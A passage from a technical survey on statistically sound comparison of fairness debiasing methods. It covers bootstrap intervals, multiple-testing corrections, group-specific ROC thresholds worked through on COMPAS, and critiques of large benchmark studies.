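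This interval covers only the choice of test rows and leaves out the seed, the training rows and the tuning, which matter more in some settings. In the speech study by Ginjala and colleagues, the word error rate for Black speakers varied by 4.68 points across six seeds, while the bootstrap interval for one run was 1.76 points wide. Enlarging their accent test set from 2,333 to 8,998 recordings made the bootstrap interval for the ratio nine times narrower but barely changed the standard deviation between seeds. On COMPAS, with about 1,234 test rows, the choice of test rows probably matters more than these other sources, and a bootstrap over rows captures most of the uncertainty.

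For a single classifier, bootstrapping the signed rate differences is better than bootstrapping the gap, because the interval for the gap will almost always lie above zero, even if the classifier is perfectly fair.

To include training variation, one can first draw from the runs with replacement, then draw test rows within each chosen run. Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, use this method with ten seeds on Adult, COMPAS and the California income data. They point out that their seeds re-split the same rows, so each interval still applies only to its own dataset.

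### When the way of averaging changes the result

Matsui Smola and Smola's theorem concerns the limits of fairness checklists, but their appendix is a good example of how to report a fragile result. They derive the least unfairness that a classifier with a given predictive signal can have when base rates differ. They measure unfairness as the demographic parity gap plus the larger of the two equalized-odds differences, and signal as the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. They then fit rules that reach this minimum exactly on the fitting rows and test whether the rules still reach it on new rows.

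They averaged over the ten seeds in two ways. The first treats the ten rules as a single system that picks one at random for each decision, so rate differences in opposite directions cancel. The second computes each rule's unfairness separately and averages the results, so random errors push the average upward.

| | Adult | COMPAS | California income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random mixture: unfairness relative to the minimum | 1.09 | 1.87 | 1.005 |
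| Random mixture: p-value | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.90 |
| Average over seeds: unfairness relative to the minimum | 1.17 | 2.60 | 1.10 |
| Average over seeds: p-value | 0.045 | 0.045 | 0.72 |

At the usual cut-off of 0.05, the excess on Adult and COMPAS is significant for the average over seeds but not for the mixture. Matsui Smola and Smola use the mixture in their figures, but they say they chose it after seeing the figures, and they also give the p-values for the average. They add that the COMPAS test has little power, because a rule with about 2.4 times the minimum unfairness would pass it. A p-value of 0.11 there is therefore hardly evidence that the rule reaches the minimum.

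The p-values 0.045 and 0.11 are not very different as evidence, and a reader who sees both is less likely to overinterpret either. Researchers comparing debiasing methods face the same choice whenever they average gaps over seeds, so they should make it before looking at the test results.

### A band around a whole frontier

An interval computed at one gap limit does not cover the rest of the curve. Taufiq, Ton and Liu (2024), in *Achievable Fairness on Your Data With Utility Guarantees*, show that a curve without intervals can mislead. They evaluated one trained model on two test splits of COMPAS, which produced two curves. For accuracies between 0.62 and 0.66, one curve had clearly larger gaps, and a reader who thought the curves came from two methods would have concluded that one method was better.

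One can build a band for the difference between two methods with the bootstrap:

1. Choose a grid of gap limits, and use validation data to fix each method's classifier at every limit.
2. Compute the difference in test accuracy at each limit.
3. Resample the runs and the test rows many times. Each time, recompute all the differences, and use their spread to get a standard error for each limit.
4. For each resample, find the largest distance from the original differences across the grid, measured in standard errors. Let c be the value that 95% of these distances stay below.
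5. Draw the band at each difference ± c standard errors.

One method is ahead wherever the band excludes zero. Using 1.96 instead of c would give an interval that covers the true difference 95% of the time at any single limit, but the true curve would fall outside the band at some limit more than 5% of the time. If the runs are repeated splits, the standard errors also need to be larger, because the splits share data.

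Taufiq and colleagues build intervals for the smallest fairness gap that any model of a given type could achieve at each accuracy. They train a YOTO network, described earlier, and measure it on separate calibration data. A method whose gap lies above the interval is probably less fair than it could be at that accuracy, but if its gap lies inside the interval, any apparent shortfall may be due to chance. The guarantee holds for one accuracy level at a time.

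One of the tools they describe is Hoeffding's inequality, which puts the true accuracy within

√[ln(2/α) / (2n)]

of the measured accuracy with probability at least 1 − α, whatever the classifier. For the 1,234 test rows of COMPAS and α = 0.05, this is ±3.9 points, compared with ±2.6 from the usual normal approximation. For a true positive rate measured on 107 women, it is ±13 points. Guarantees with so few assumptions are often too wide to separate methods on small datasets.

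In *Inference for an Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, the econometricians Liu and Molinari study the frontier over all possible classifiers that use a given set of features. They use Liang and colleagues' version of the frontier, which has one group's error rate on each axis. The pairs of error rates that classifiers can reach form a convex set, which can be described by its support function, a measure of how far the set extends for each weighting of the two error rates. Liu and Molinari estimate this function from data and derive the sampling distribution of the estimate jointly over all weightings, which lets them test hypotheses about the frontier.

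One such test checks whether an existing algorithm lies on the frontier. If it doesn't, another algorithm dominates it on the two groups' error rates and the difference between them. This matters in US discrimination cases, where an employer's practice can be unlawful if a less discriminatory alternative would serve the business equally well. The 2025 version applies the method to algorithms used in hospital care management and finds alternatives that improve both accuracy and fairness.

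Liu and colleagues extend the test to data where outcomes are missing for some people, such as defendants who stayed in jail. For classification error and demographic parity, they can sometimes show that an algorithm is off the frontier whatever the missing outcomes were. In that case, they construct a single alternative that, for all possible values of those outcomes, is more accurate for both groups and at least as fair.

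Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025), in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, bound the error along the entire frontier for linear models that predict a number. The bound shrinks with the square root of each group's sample size, so halving the bound takes about four times as many people in each group. They also show that estimation error can raise one group's error while lowering the other's, which moves the model away from the trade-off its designer chose.

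These results concern how far an algorithm is from the best possible one. The paired difference between two debiasing methods is a more direct way to choose between them.

### Many comparisons and many choices

Ten methods make 45 pairs. Comparing every pair on five datasets, with two protected attributes and three metrics, requires 1,350 tests. About 68 of these would be significant at the 5% level even if all the methods were equally good. Comparing each method only with one baseline among the ten reduces the number of tests to 270.

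The Bonferroni correction divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests and is valid however the tests are related. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict and limits the expected share of false findings among those reported. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no larger than 0.05 × (its rank)/m, and treats that result and all those before it as significant. For the p-values 0.004, 0.011, 0.028, 0.045 and 0.30, the limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the first three results are significant. Only the first would be significant with Bonferroni, and the first four would be with no correction.

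Ginjala and colleagues applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction across seven demographic attributes when they tested how audio compression affects fairness. Two effects remained significant, in opposite directions, and they did not infer a mechanism from them. They also chose their main attribute and metric before seeing any results, which protects the main finding better than correcting afterwards.

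Corrections for multiple testing cover only the reported tests, so they can't account for choices such as how to code age or which small groups to drop. A multiverse analysis, a method from psychology, makes these choices explicit by running every reasonable combination. In *One Model Many Scores*, Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023) apply it to ACSPublicCoverage, with race as the protected attribute and the maximum version of the equalized-odds gap as the fairness metric. Nine design decisions, including the features, the coding of income, the type of model and the threshold, give 61,440 combinations.

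Simson and colleagues also tested what happens when only the evaluation changes. They compared all racial groups with one another or just the majority with everyone else, kept or excluded small groups, and tested on everyone or on one of six subsets, such as Los Angeles alone or citizens only. These choices give 28 ways to score a single model, and the resulting gaps differed widely. Someone could therefore make a discriminatory model look fair without changing the model or the metric, a practice they call fairness hacking.

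To compare two methods, one can run both under every combination of the researcher's choices, or under a random sample of combinations if the full grid is too large, and report how often each method wins and which choices reverse the result. A method that wins in 90% of the combinations has been shown to be robust to those choices. Because the combinations reuse the same people, the paired interval is still needed to judge whether the method would win on new data.

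### A reporting checklist

- The main comparison, metric, protected attribute and gap limits, with the date or document that fixed them.
- Any choice made or changed after seeing test results, and what the original choice would have shown.
- What varied between runs: the seed, the split, or both.
- The number of test rows in each combination of group and label.
- The number of settings tried for each method, and the rule for selecting classifiers on validation data.
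- The difference between the methods in every run, for both accuracy and the gap.
- The average differences with 95% intervals, corrected for overlapping splits.
- How often each method failed to meet the gap limit.
- The smallest difference the experiment could have detected with 80% power.
- What any bootstrap resampled, and whether a band holds at each point or for the whole curve.
- The number of comparisons made, including unreported ones, and the correction used.
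- The test predictions, or the confusion-matrix counts for each group and run.

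## Group-specific thresholds as the baseline to beat

The simplest way to shrink an equalized-odds gap is to train an ordinary model and give each group its own score threshold, as Hardt and colleagues proposed in 2016. A newer debiasing method is worth the extra trouble only if it beats this baseline. Cruz and Hardt compared the two approaches on equal terms, using thousands of models, and found no method that beat group-specific thresholds, although many papers report that their own methods do.

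### One ROC curve per group

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots a score's true positive rate (vertical axis) against its false positive rate (horizontal axis) at every threshold. A very high threshold labels nobody positive and gives the point (0, 0), a very low one gives (1, 1), and the thresholds in between trace a curve that bows towards the top left corner.

Each protected group has its own ROC curve. Equalized odds requires all groups to be at the same point of the plot, but the curves may meet only at the two ends, where everyone gets the same prediction. Random mixing makes more points reachable, as it did for pairs of classifiers. By choosing at random between two thresholds for each person in a group, a system can reach every point in the curve's convex hull, the area inside a string pulled tight around it. A classifier built from the score can satisfy equalized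 odds at any point where the groups' hulls overlap, and the best such point lies on the upper left edge of the overlap. At each false positive rate, that edge follows the group with the lowest hull, so the group for which the score works worst limits the true positive rate for all groups.

ProPublica's COMPAS counts are simple enough to work through by hand. They include only a higher-risk or lower-risk label, so each group's curve has one point between its two ends. Written as (false positive rate, true positive rate), that point is (0.45, 0.72) for Black defendants and (0.23, 0.52) for white defendants. Straight lines from each point to (0, 0) and (1, 1) form the upper edges of that group's hull. The two groups' edges cross at (0.383, 0.616), which is the most accurate point in the overlap.

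To reach it, one would change a random 14.5% of Black defendants' higher-risk labels to low-risk and a random 19.4% of white defendants' low-risk labels to higher-risk. Accuracy would fall from 65.1% to 61.6%. The gap would close partly because white defendants' false positive rate would rise from 23% to 38%.

### Allowing a gap of r

Few debiasing methods reach a gap of exactly zero, so a fair comparison needs thresholds that stop at the same gap as the rival. Cruz and Hardt find them with a linear program, which is an optimisation problem whose objective and limits are all linear. For accuracy, it minimises

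p₀ × FPR + p₁ × (1 − TPR),

where p₀ and p₁ are the shares of actual negatives and positives, and FPR and TPR are the rates for everyone together. The unknowns are one pair of rates for each group s, and they must meet these conditions:

- The point (FPR_s, TPR_s) lies in the hull of group s.
- For any two groups a and b, |FPR_a − FPR_b| ≤ r and |TPR_a − TPR_b| ≤ r.

The overall rates are weighted averages of the group rates, and the hulls are polygons, so everything is linear and standard software usually needs only a few seconds. If a false positive costs more than a false negative, the user multiplies the two terms of the objective by their costs. The gap here is the maximum version. Solving the program for the COMPAS counts gives:

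| Largest gap allowed | False positive rate, Black and white | True positive rate, Black and white | Higher-risk labels lowered (Black) | Low-risk labels raised (white) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38%, 38% | 62%, 62% | 14.5% | 19.4% | 61.6% |
| 0.05 | 40%, 35% | 65%, 60% | 10.3% | 15.4% | 62.5% |
| 0.10 | 42%, 32% | 68%, 58% | 6.0% | 11.4% | 63.3% |
| No limit | 45%, 23% | 72%, 52% | 0 | 0 | 65.1% |

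These are rates on the same people that the program was fitted to, so results on new defendants would be a little worse.

### Two errors and how unprocessing removes them

Suppose a new method reaches 62.0% accuracy on these data with a gap of 0.05. Group-specific thresholds allowed the same gap would do better, at 62.5%. The new method would look like an improvement only when compared with exact postprocessing, which allows no gap and reaches 61.6%. Cruz and Hardt identify comparing methods at different gaps as a common error in earlier papers and attribute it mainly to software. An efficient procedure for exact equality had existed since 2016, but popular packages had none for a chosen gap.

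The other error is comparing methods that use different base models. If a new method trains gradient boosting and the baseline applies thresholds to a logistic regression, the new method may outperform the baseline because gradient boosting predicts better. Using the same base model doesn't always solve this, because an in-training method changes the model, and its ordinary counterpart may not be obvious.

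Unprocessing gets the counterpart from the debiased model itself. The researcher keeps the model's scores, discards its thresholds, and sets new group-specific thresholds for the highest accuracy with no limit on the gap. In the linear program, this means setting r too high to constrain the solution. The resulting accuracy measures how good the scores are, and the researcher can then rerun the program on the same scores at any r.

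Cruz and Hardt explain the idea with two models. A is an ordinary model with high accuracy and a large gap, and B is a debiased model with lower accuracy and a small gap, so neither dominates the other. Suppose A has an accuracy of 0.820, and B has an accuracy of 0.805 and a gap of 0.05 (the numbers are invented). Unprocessing B might raise its accuracy to 0.814, with a gap nearly as large as A's. A's scores are then better, so A with thresholds set for a gap of 0.05 should beat B, perhaps with an accuracy of 0.809. If B had reached 0.825 after unprocessing, its scores would have been the better choice, again with thresholds.

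They repeated this with real pairs of models on ACSIncome, choosing model A for its accuracy and model B for its average of accuracy and fairness. In all four pairs they show, the model with the higher unprocessed accuracy also had the better curve after thresholding.

Unprocessing hardly changes a model trained without a fairness constraint. Such training tends to produce calibrated scores, meaning that about 60% of people with a score of 0.6 are positive, whatever their group. Predicting "positive" is then the better guess for anyone who scores above 0.5, so 0.5 is the most accurate threshold in every group. If false positives and false negatives have different costs, the best threshold is still the same for every group, and equals the cost of a false positive divided by the sum of the two costs. Debiasing pulls the groups' scores away from calibration, and separate thresholds can undo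 much of that.

### The experiment with 11,000 models

The main study used the five folktables tasks, with race as the protected attribute and four groups: white, Black, Asian and other. Cruz and Hardt combined four base models (gradient boosting, random forests, neural networks and logistic regression) with five debiasing methods. Learned fair representations, the correlation remover and exponentiated gradient work with all four base models, the grid-search reduction works with three, and FairGBM is a version of gradient boosting with fairness constraints. Together with the four ordinary models, that makes 20 pairings. On each dataset they then took these steps:

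1. Train 50 models of each pairing with randomly drawn settings, 1,000 in all, on 60% of the rows.
2. Unprocess every model on the 20% of rows kept for validation.
3. Select the single model with the highest unprocessed accuracy, ignoring fairness.
4. Solve the linear program for that model's scores, from r = 0 up to the model's own gap in steps of 0.01.
5. Measure the thresholded versions and all 1,000 original models on the remaining 20%.

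On every dataset, the thresholded versions of the selected model either dominated every other model or matched it within a 95% bootstrap interval, so a rival may have been slightly ahead in places. The bootstrap resamples only the test rows, but the smallest of the five test sets has more than 120,000 people, so sampling error is small. The selection procedure also favoured the rivals, as described earlier.

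The thresholds also took little time to compute, whereas fitting exponentiated gradient or the grid search took ten to a hundred times as long as fitting ordinary gradient boosting.

Cruz and Hardt repeated the study with only white and Black people, since many debiasing methods were designed for two groups. The conclusion held, but this was a weaker test because there was less disparity to remove. The selected model's gap on ACSIncome was 0.16 instead of 0.38, and on ACSMobility and ACSEmployment it was below 0.01.

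They also trained 1,000 models on the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey, where the task is to predict whether someone will use medical services at least ten times in a year. Thresholds again matched or beat every other method. But the dataset has only 49,075 rows, so the intervals were the widest in the study, and a real advantage for another method could easily fall inside them. In all, they trained 11,000 models: 5,000 with four groups, 5,000 with two, and 1,000 on the medical data.

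### When the most accurate model is a debiased one

On three of the five census tasks, the selected model was not an ordinary one.

| Task | Selected model | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ACSIncome | Gradient boosting | 82.1% |
| ACSPublicCoverage | Gradient boosting | 80.8% |
| ACSTravelTime | Gradient boosting with the correlation remover | 71.3% |
| ACSMobility | Gradient boosting with the grid-search reduction | 77.0% |
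| ACSEmployment | Gradient boosting with the correlation remover | 83.1% |

On those three tasks the debiased model had the most accurate scores, and applying thresholds to those scores produced the frontier, so the study doesn't show that debiased training is useless. Cruz and Hardt reason that such a method helps by improving prediction, because its scores give the highest accuracy even after the constraint is removed. They suggest that part of the gain may come from extra computing time, since some of these methods train many models while the ordinary pipeline trains one.

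The margins may also be tiny. In the comparison restricted to gradient boosting, the paper lists a grid-search model as the best on ACSEmployment, at 83.1%, the same as the correlation-remover model that won overall. When the best of 1,000 models is that close to the next, chance can decide which method ranks first.

The result supports including debiased models among the candidates, selecting the one with the highest unprocessed accuracy, and using group-specific thresholds to set its fairness gap. On those three tasks, this differs slightly from training only ordinary models and thresholding the best one.

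### Why good scores are enough

Hardt and colleagues proved in 2016 that no classifier beats group-specific thresholds if the scores are perfect, meaning that each person's score R is the true probability that someone with their features and group is positive. Given any other classifier, we can replace its decision for each person with the one it makes for a randomly chosen person with the same R and group. This leaves every group's true and false positive rates unchanged, because the other features carry no further information about the label once R and the group are known. A rule that uses only R and the group can therefore match any classifier in both accuracy and gap. The argument works for exact equalized odds and for any limit r on the gap.

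No trained model knows R exactly. A further theorem, which Cruz and Hardt cite as Theorem 4.5 and which is Theorem 5.6 in the October 2016 version, bounds the loss from using an estimate. It applies to exact equalized odds:

extra loss ≤ 2√2 × d.

Here d measures how far the estimated scores are from R. It is the largest difference between the shares of people above a threshold under the two scores, over all thresholds and all combinations of group and label. If d is 0.01, the bound is 2.8 percentage points of accuracy. Published methods often differ by less than that, so the theorem makes the experimental result plausible but doesn't guarantee it. Cruz and Hardt suspect that gradient boosting gets close to R on large tables.

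### When the scores are not good enough

Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017) showed in *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* that correcting a model after training can be worse than the best alternative. In an invented example of how this can happen, two groups are equal in size, and 90% of group 1 but only 10% of group 0 are positive. The only feature is a test that correctly classifies 80% of positives and 80% of negatives in each group.

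The most accurate classifier ignores the test and predicts "yes" for everyone in group 1 and "no" for everyone in group 0. It is 90% accurate and has the largest possible gap. If postprocessing has only these decisions to work with, its only information about a person is their group. The best it can do under equalized odds is to treat everyone alike, which gives 50% accuracy. A classifier that follows the test would be 80% accurate with no gap.

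Postprocessing finds that classifier when it has the true probabilities. After a positive test, the probability is 0.97 in group 1 and 0.31 in group 0. After a negative test, it is 0.69 in group 1 and 0.03 in group 0. Thresholds of 0.8 for group 1 and 0.2 for group 0 therefore reproduce the test exactly. The failure came from reducing the scores to decisions, which discarded this information. A model that learns poor scores can lose it too.

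Woodworth and colleagues propose a statistically optimal two-step procedure. They also show that learning under exact equalized odds is, in general, about as hard computationally as learning a classifier with no assumptions about the data, so practical versions need a looser condition.

Cruz and Hardt found no counterexample among their 11,000 models, but they expect one to be more likely on small datasets, where scores are further from R. A model can also rank first on overall accuracy while scoring a small group badly, and that group's curve then limits what thresholds can achieve. Thresholding the five or ten most accurate models instead of one, and choosing among them on validation data at the gap limit that matters, takes little extra work.

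### Decisions that may not use the group

Group-specific thresholds require the system to know each person's group when it decides. US employment law separates disparate treatment (intentionally treating people differently because of a protected attribute) from disparate impact (a neutral practice that has unequal effects). Cen, Karthik and colleagues (2025) note in *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* that courts usually assess algorithms for disparate impact, but that some people think an algorithm with protected attributes among its inputs calls for a disparate-treatment analysis. Race-specific thresholds are a clear example of such an algorithm, because they use race directly to set the cut-off.

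Cruz and Hardt's result doesn't remove the need to know each person's group at decision time to apply group thresholds. Many in-training methods need the group only for training, so where the law or missing data rules out group thresholds, the choice is among those methods. The census tables include race as a feature, so the study doesn't show how the methods would rank if none of them could use it at decision time. Group thresholds can still serve as a reference line, since the distance from that line to the best permitted method estimates the accuracy lost by not using the group.

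Another baseline to include is an ordinary model trained without the protected attribute. In the Adult results of *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier*, an ordinary network without the sex column had an accuracy of 79.0% and a mean rate difference of 0.036. The most accurate debiasing method with a mean rate difference of at most 0.05 reached 79.2%, and that improvement is well within the variation between folds. Dropping the attribute won't work everywhere, because other features often reveal the group, which is why Hardt and colleagues rejected it as a general solution.

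Sometimes the available group attribute has been altered to protect privacy. Ordinary postprocessing with the altered attribute doesn't ensure equalized odds for the true groups. *Fair Learning with Private Demographic Data* (2020) changes the linear program to require equalized odds for the true groups, although the decision rule uses only the altered attribute.

### Decisions that may not be random

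The COMPAS example needed a lot of randomness because the data had no scores between "low" and "higher" risk. With a more detailed score, a group needs at most two thresholds. People below the lower threshold get a "no", people above the upper one get a "yes", and only those in between get a random answer.

Allowing a small difference between groups can remove the need for random decisions. In one of Cruz and Hardt's examples, exact equality required them, but at a tolerance of r = 0.05 every group had a single fixed threshold. Equal true positive rates alone never require randomness if the ROC curves are continuous, because each group's threshold can be set to give the chosen rate. An organisation that can't accept random decisions can search fixed thresholds directly. Exponentiated gradient also decides at random, so the objection to randomness applies to it as much as to thresholds.

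### COMPAS and photographs

Cruz and Hardt left out COMPAS because of its data problems, and they did not test images or text. In *Rethinking Pareto Frontier*, Chai, Lu and Wang (2026) cover COMPAS, Adult and CelebA, a set of face photographs labelled for attractiveness. They compare G-STAR, a version of group thresholds, with methods that retrain only the last layer of a neural network. Their own method retrains that layer with a separate constant for each group, which has the same effect as a separate threshold. The gap is the sum of the two rate differences, by race on COMPAS and by sex on Adult and CelebA. All figures are percentages.

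| Method | COMPAS, accuracy and gap | Adult, accuracy and gap | CelebA, accuracy and gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 65.6, 38.9 | 85.2, 20.7 | 82.7, 26.4 |
| Random flipping of decisions | 62.3, 9.9 | 82.1, 10.8 | 79.6, 11.8 |
| Group thresholds | 63.6, 2.2 | 82.1, 3.0 | 80.8, 5.5 |
| Retraining, DFR | 63.7, 3.3 | 83.2, 5.4 | 81.2, 4.8 |
| Retraining, SELF | 63.7, 5.0 | 83.5, 7.1 | 81.7, 4.1 |
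| Retraining with group constants | 63.9, 1.0 | 83.5, 3.1 | 81.5, 3.0 |

Hardt and colleagues designed random flipping for models that output only decisions, and the COMPAS example used it. Chai and colleagues prove that flipping is never the best choice when scores are available and the ROC curves bow outwards, because one can always lower both groups' false positive rates by the same amount, which raises accuracy without changing the gap. On all three of their datasets, group-specific thresholds had a much smaller gap than flipping at similar or higher accuracy. Using flipping as the postprocessing baseline therefore makes postprocessing look weaker than it is.

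The evidence against thresholds on the two tables is weak. Chai and colleagues averaged three runs, and their method's lead of 1.3 accuracy points on Adult has an uncertainty of about two points either way, if the published ± figures are standard deviations. The COMPAS gaps of 1.0 and 2.2 points are suspiciously small, since even a perfectly fair classifier would show a summed gap by race of about 6 points on average with about 1,230 test rows. This suggests that someone chose the settings using the test results.

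The evidence against thresholds is stronger on CelebA. All three retraining methods were more accurate than thresholds and had smaller gaps, and the difference between a gap of 3.0 and the thresholds' 5.5 is hard to attribute to chance. Some of this advantage may come from how the thresholds were fitted. The paper describes only a training set and a test set, so the thresholds were apparently fitted on training rows, where a large network's scores are unrealistically good. Cruz and Hardt fitted theirs on separate validation rows. The results also lack an unprocessing step, which would show whether retraining improved the scores or only moved the thresholds. The claim that thresholds are enough remains unproven for photographs, and this evidence points against it.

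### The best attainable frontier

Chai and colleagues also estimate the best frontier that any debiasing of a given network could reach. They treat the two groups' true positive and true negative rates as four free variables and look for the highest accuracy at each size of fairness gap. The main constraint is that neither group's accuracy can exceed what ordinary training achieves. For equalized odds, this frontier is almost flat, which they take as a sign that equalized odds does not inherently reduce accuracy.

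The frontier may be flat mostly because of how the problem is formulated. If both groups in the COMPAS counts had a true positive rate of 51.1% and a false positive rate of 22.7%, each would keep its present accuracy and the gap would be zero. These rates come from simple arithmetic, with no check on whether any score could reach them for Black defendants. The frontier is a valid ceiling under its assumptions, but a method can fall below it even when no better result is attainable. For actual thresholds, Chai and colleagues estimate that exact equalized odds lowers accuracy by 1.3 points on COMPAS, 2.9 on CelebA and 4.4 on Adult, assuming that scores follow bell curves of equal width.

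*Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* measures utility as the information a prediction gives about the label, and violation as the information it gives about the group once the label is known. One theorem shows that randomly mixing classifiers fills in the frontier's inward bends and that each mixture needs only two fixed classifiers, much as two thresholds are enough on an ROC curve. Another shows that if the features carry no information about the group beyond what the label gives, and every label occurs in every group, the best classifier with no violation is the best one that ignores the group. The invented test above meets these conditions, so following it is the best fair option, and gaining the extra ten points of accuracy requires using the group and violating equalized odds.

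For COMPAS, the paper reports each method's best accuracy among models whose mean rate difference, averaged over five folds, is under a limit. It includes results for both fixed decisions and decisions drawn at random according to the score.

| Limit on the gap | Best accuracy, fixed decisions | Best accuracy, random draws |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50.0% | 54.6% |
| 0.02 | 52.3% | 56.1% |
| 0.05 | 57.9% | 56.7% |

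At the strictest limit, fixed decisions were no better than a constant answer, probably because the limit was too strict for the sample size. On a fold of about 1,056 people, a useful and perfectly fair classifier would still show a mean rate difference of about 0.03 by chance, so the models that meet a limit of 0.01 or 0.02 are mostly those that give nearly everyone the same answer.

The paper describes Fairlearn's threshold optimizer but doesn't include it in these COMPAS results, so the results neither confirm nor contradict Cruz and Hardt. The hand-solved example suggests that the optimizer would have been competitive. In that example, randomly changing some of Northpointe's labels gave 62.5% accuracy at a gap of 0.05, 9 points better than always answering "no" on those rows. The best fixed decisions in the table are 8 points better than a constant answer, with a standard deviation of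 7 points between folds. However, the rows differ, and the hand-solved figure comes from the data it was fitted to. A proper test would fit thresholds to the paper's own networks on held-out rows and score them on the same folds.

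## What large comparisons found about which method is best

Cruz and Hardt found that group-specific thresholds matched or beat every other method on large census tables. Most other large comparisons rank debiasing methods, often without including group-specific thresholds as a baseline, and they disagree about which is best. In an early comparison from 2019, Friedler and colleagues found that changing only the split between training and test rows could noticeably change how fair a method appeared, which is a reason to be cautious about such rankings.

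### Seventeen methods on eight tasks

Chen and colleagues tested 17 methods, counting variants separately, on eight tasks, each combining a dataset with a protected attribute. They applied the methods to seven ordinary models and repeated each run 50 times, with a new data split each time. They then ranked the methods by Fairea's area score, using 15 pairs of a performance metric and a fairness metric. The seven models and 15 metric pairs gave 105 scenarios per task.

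Fairway was the overall leader. It removes ambiguous training rows and then optimises the model for performance and fairness together. It came first in 30% of scenarios, but other methods led on most of the tasks.

| Task | Method that led most often | Its share of scenarios | Fairway's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | Prejudice remover, tied with reject option classification | 20% | 15% |
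| Adult, race | Disparate impact remover | 46% | 9% |
| COMPAS, sex | Optimized preprocessing | 77% | 20% |
| COMPAS, race | Fairway | 66% | 66% |
| German Credit, sex | Meta fair classifier | 63% | 61% |
| German Credit, age | Meta fair classifier | 67% | 25% |
| Bank, age | Calibrated equalized odds | 57% | 22% |
| Medical survey, race | Reject option classification | 39% | 18% |

Optimized preprocessing, which randomly alters features and labels according to a learned rule, performed best in 77% of scenarios on COMPAS with sex as the protected attribute, but in none of those on Adult. A researcher who had tested it only on COMPAS would have recommended it.

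These shares overstate how clearly any method won. The shares for all 17 methods add up to about 400% on German Credit by sex, so on average four methods shared first place. Ties are common because Fairea doesn't rank the methods that improve both performance and fairness. Over all tasks, between two and three methods shared first place on average, so 17 equally good methods would each have led in about 14% of scenarios. Fairway led in about twice that share. The scenarios also overlap heavily, since the 15 metric pairs are computed from the same predictions.

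Reweighing looks better if the aim is to avoid bad results. It beat Fairea's baseline in 77% of runs, more often than any other method, although it led in only 13% of scenarios. It made both performance and fairness worse in 12% of runs, compared with 25% for all methods together.

The postprocessing method that targets equalized odds led in only 4% of scenarios, but the version tested flips decisions at random, which Chai and colleagues showed to be weaker than setting thresholds on scores. Reject option classification is closer to group-specific thresholds, because when a score is near the cut-off, it gives the favourable decision to people in the disadvantaged group and the unfavourable one to everyone else. Its best variant led in 23% of scenarios, third overall.

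### The case for HSIC

Han and colleagues ran 45,079 experiments for their Fair Fairness Benchmark, using 14,428 hours of GPU time. They concluded that the HSIC penalty gives the best trade-off overall and that adversarial debiasing is unstable. HSIC's lead was clearest on tabular data, and it did relatively worse on images.

The conclusion about tabular data comes from plots that pool nine datasets, with each result divided by the ordinary model's. COMPAS is not one of the nine. Han and colleagues themselves marked three of the nine, ACSEmployment, ACSPublicCoverage and ACSMobility, as having too little bias for assessing fairness methods.

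Dividing by a tiny gap magnifies noise. On ACSMobility by sex, the ordinary network's demographic parity gap averaged 0.18 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 0.17. On the pooled plot, an ordinary run one standard deviation below the average would appear to have removed 94% of the gap, and one that was a standard deviation above would appear to have nearly doubled the gap.

The comparison also depends on which fairness metrics are used. Han and colleagues evaluated HSIC on the demographic parity gap and on the area between the two groups' cumulative score distributions. That area is zero when the groups have identical score distributions, which is the condition HSIC targets. Their equalized-odds plots include only the ordinary model and two gap penalties, so the benchmark doesn't show which method is best on equalized odds.

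### The same code with other training settings

Ganesh, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Different Horses for Different Courses*, reused the benchmark's code to test whether HSIC's lead depended on how the networks were trained. They compared seven in-processing methods on seven datasets. For each dataset, they tried seven combinations of batch size, learning rate and network architecture, with three control values per method and several seeds. Their main plots show accuracy against the demographic parity gap.

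On Adult, HSIC had the better trade-off at the benchmark's own settings, but the prejudice remover and the gap penalty for demographic parity did as well or better at other settings. With large batches and a high learning rate, most of the methods that had done well failed to converge. Adversarial debiasing and LAFTR gave small gaps at those settings, which is a good result only if their accuracy stayed high.

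HSIC was also less impressive on COMPAS and German Credit. Ganesh and colleagues suggest that small batches are the cause, because HSIC estimates dependence by comparing pairs of people within a batch. This is plausible, since a batch of 32, the size Han and colleagues used on COMPAS, contains 496 pairs, while a batch of 4,096, their size for ACSIncome, contains about 8.4 million. But test-set noise is also large on these datasets, and the plots aren't enough to tell the two explanations apart.

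LAFTR did poorly on most datasets but well on COMPAS. Ganesh and colleagues think this may be because COMPAS has the fewest input columns after preparation, which would make it easier to learn a representation. But the benchmark's own description of the data lists 405 columns for COMPAS, 101 for Adult and 58 for German Credit, so LAFTR's success on COMPAS remains unexplained.

They then pooled all the settings and kept each method's non-dominated runs. Several methods were competitive on almost every dataset. Three stood out on Adult, and all seven were close on German Credit. They conclude that most methods can reach similar trade-offs with tuning.

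I expect this to hold for the leading methods on Adult, but the evidence for "most methods" is weaker. Keeping the best single runs favors methods whose results vary a lot from run to run. On German Credit, the noise is large enough that seven methods could look alike even if they differed. The search also left out strong penalties. For every method except LAFTR, the highest control value was less than half the highest that Han and colleagues tried.

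*Where to Intervene?* (2026) found that tuning in-processing methods, with 25 combinations of settings for each, changed the trade-offs only slightly. The data were artificial versions of Adult, COMPAS and ACSIncome, generated with added noise to protect the privacy of the people in the originals. This result doesn't directly contradict Ganesh and colleagues, because they varied how the underlying network learned, while the 25 combinations varied the fairness mechanism's own settings. The noise in the data may also have hidden some of the benefit of tuning.

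### Running time and changed predictions

If several methods have similar frontiers, practitioners can choose between them on other criteria. Ganesh and colleagues measured training time and ambiguity, which is the share of people whose prediction changes between models of similar accuracy.

| Method | Time, Adult | Time, ACSIncome | Ambiguity, Adult | Ambiguity, ACSIncome | Ambiguity, COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
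| Ordinary network | 1 min 40 s | 7 min 10 s | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.93 |
| Gap penalty, demographic parity | 1 min 40 s | 7 min 10 s | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| Gap penalty, equalized odds | 1 min 45 s | 9 min 50 s | 0.37 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
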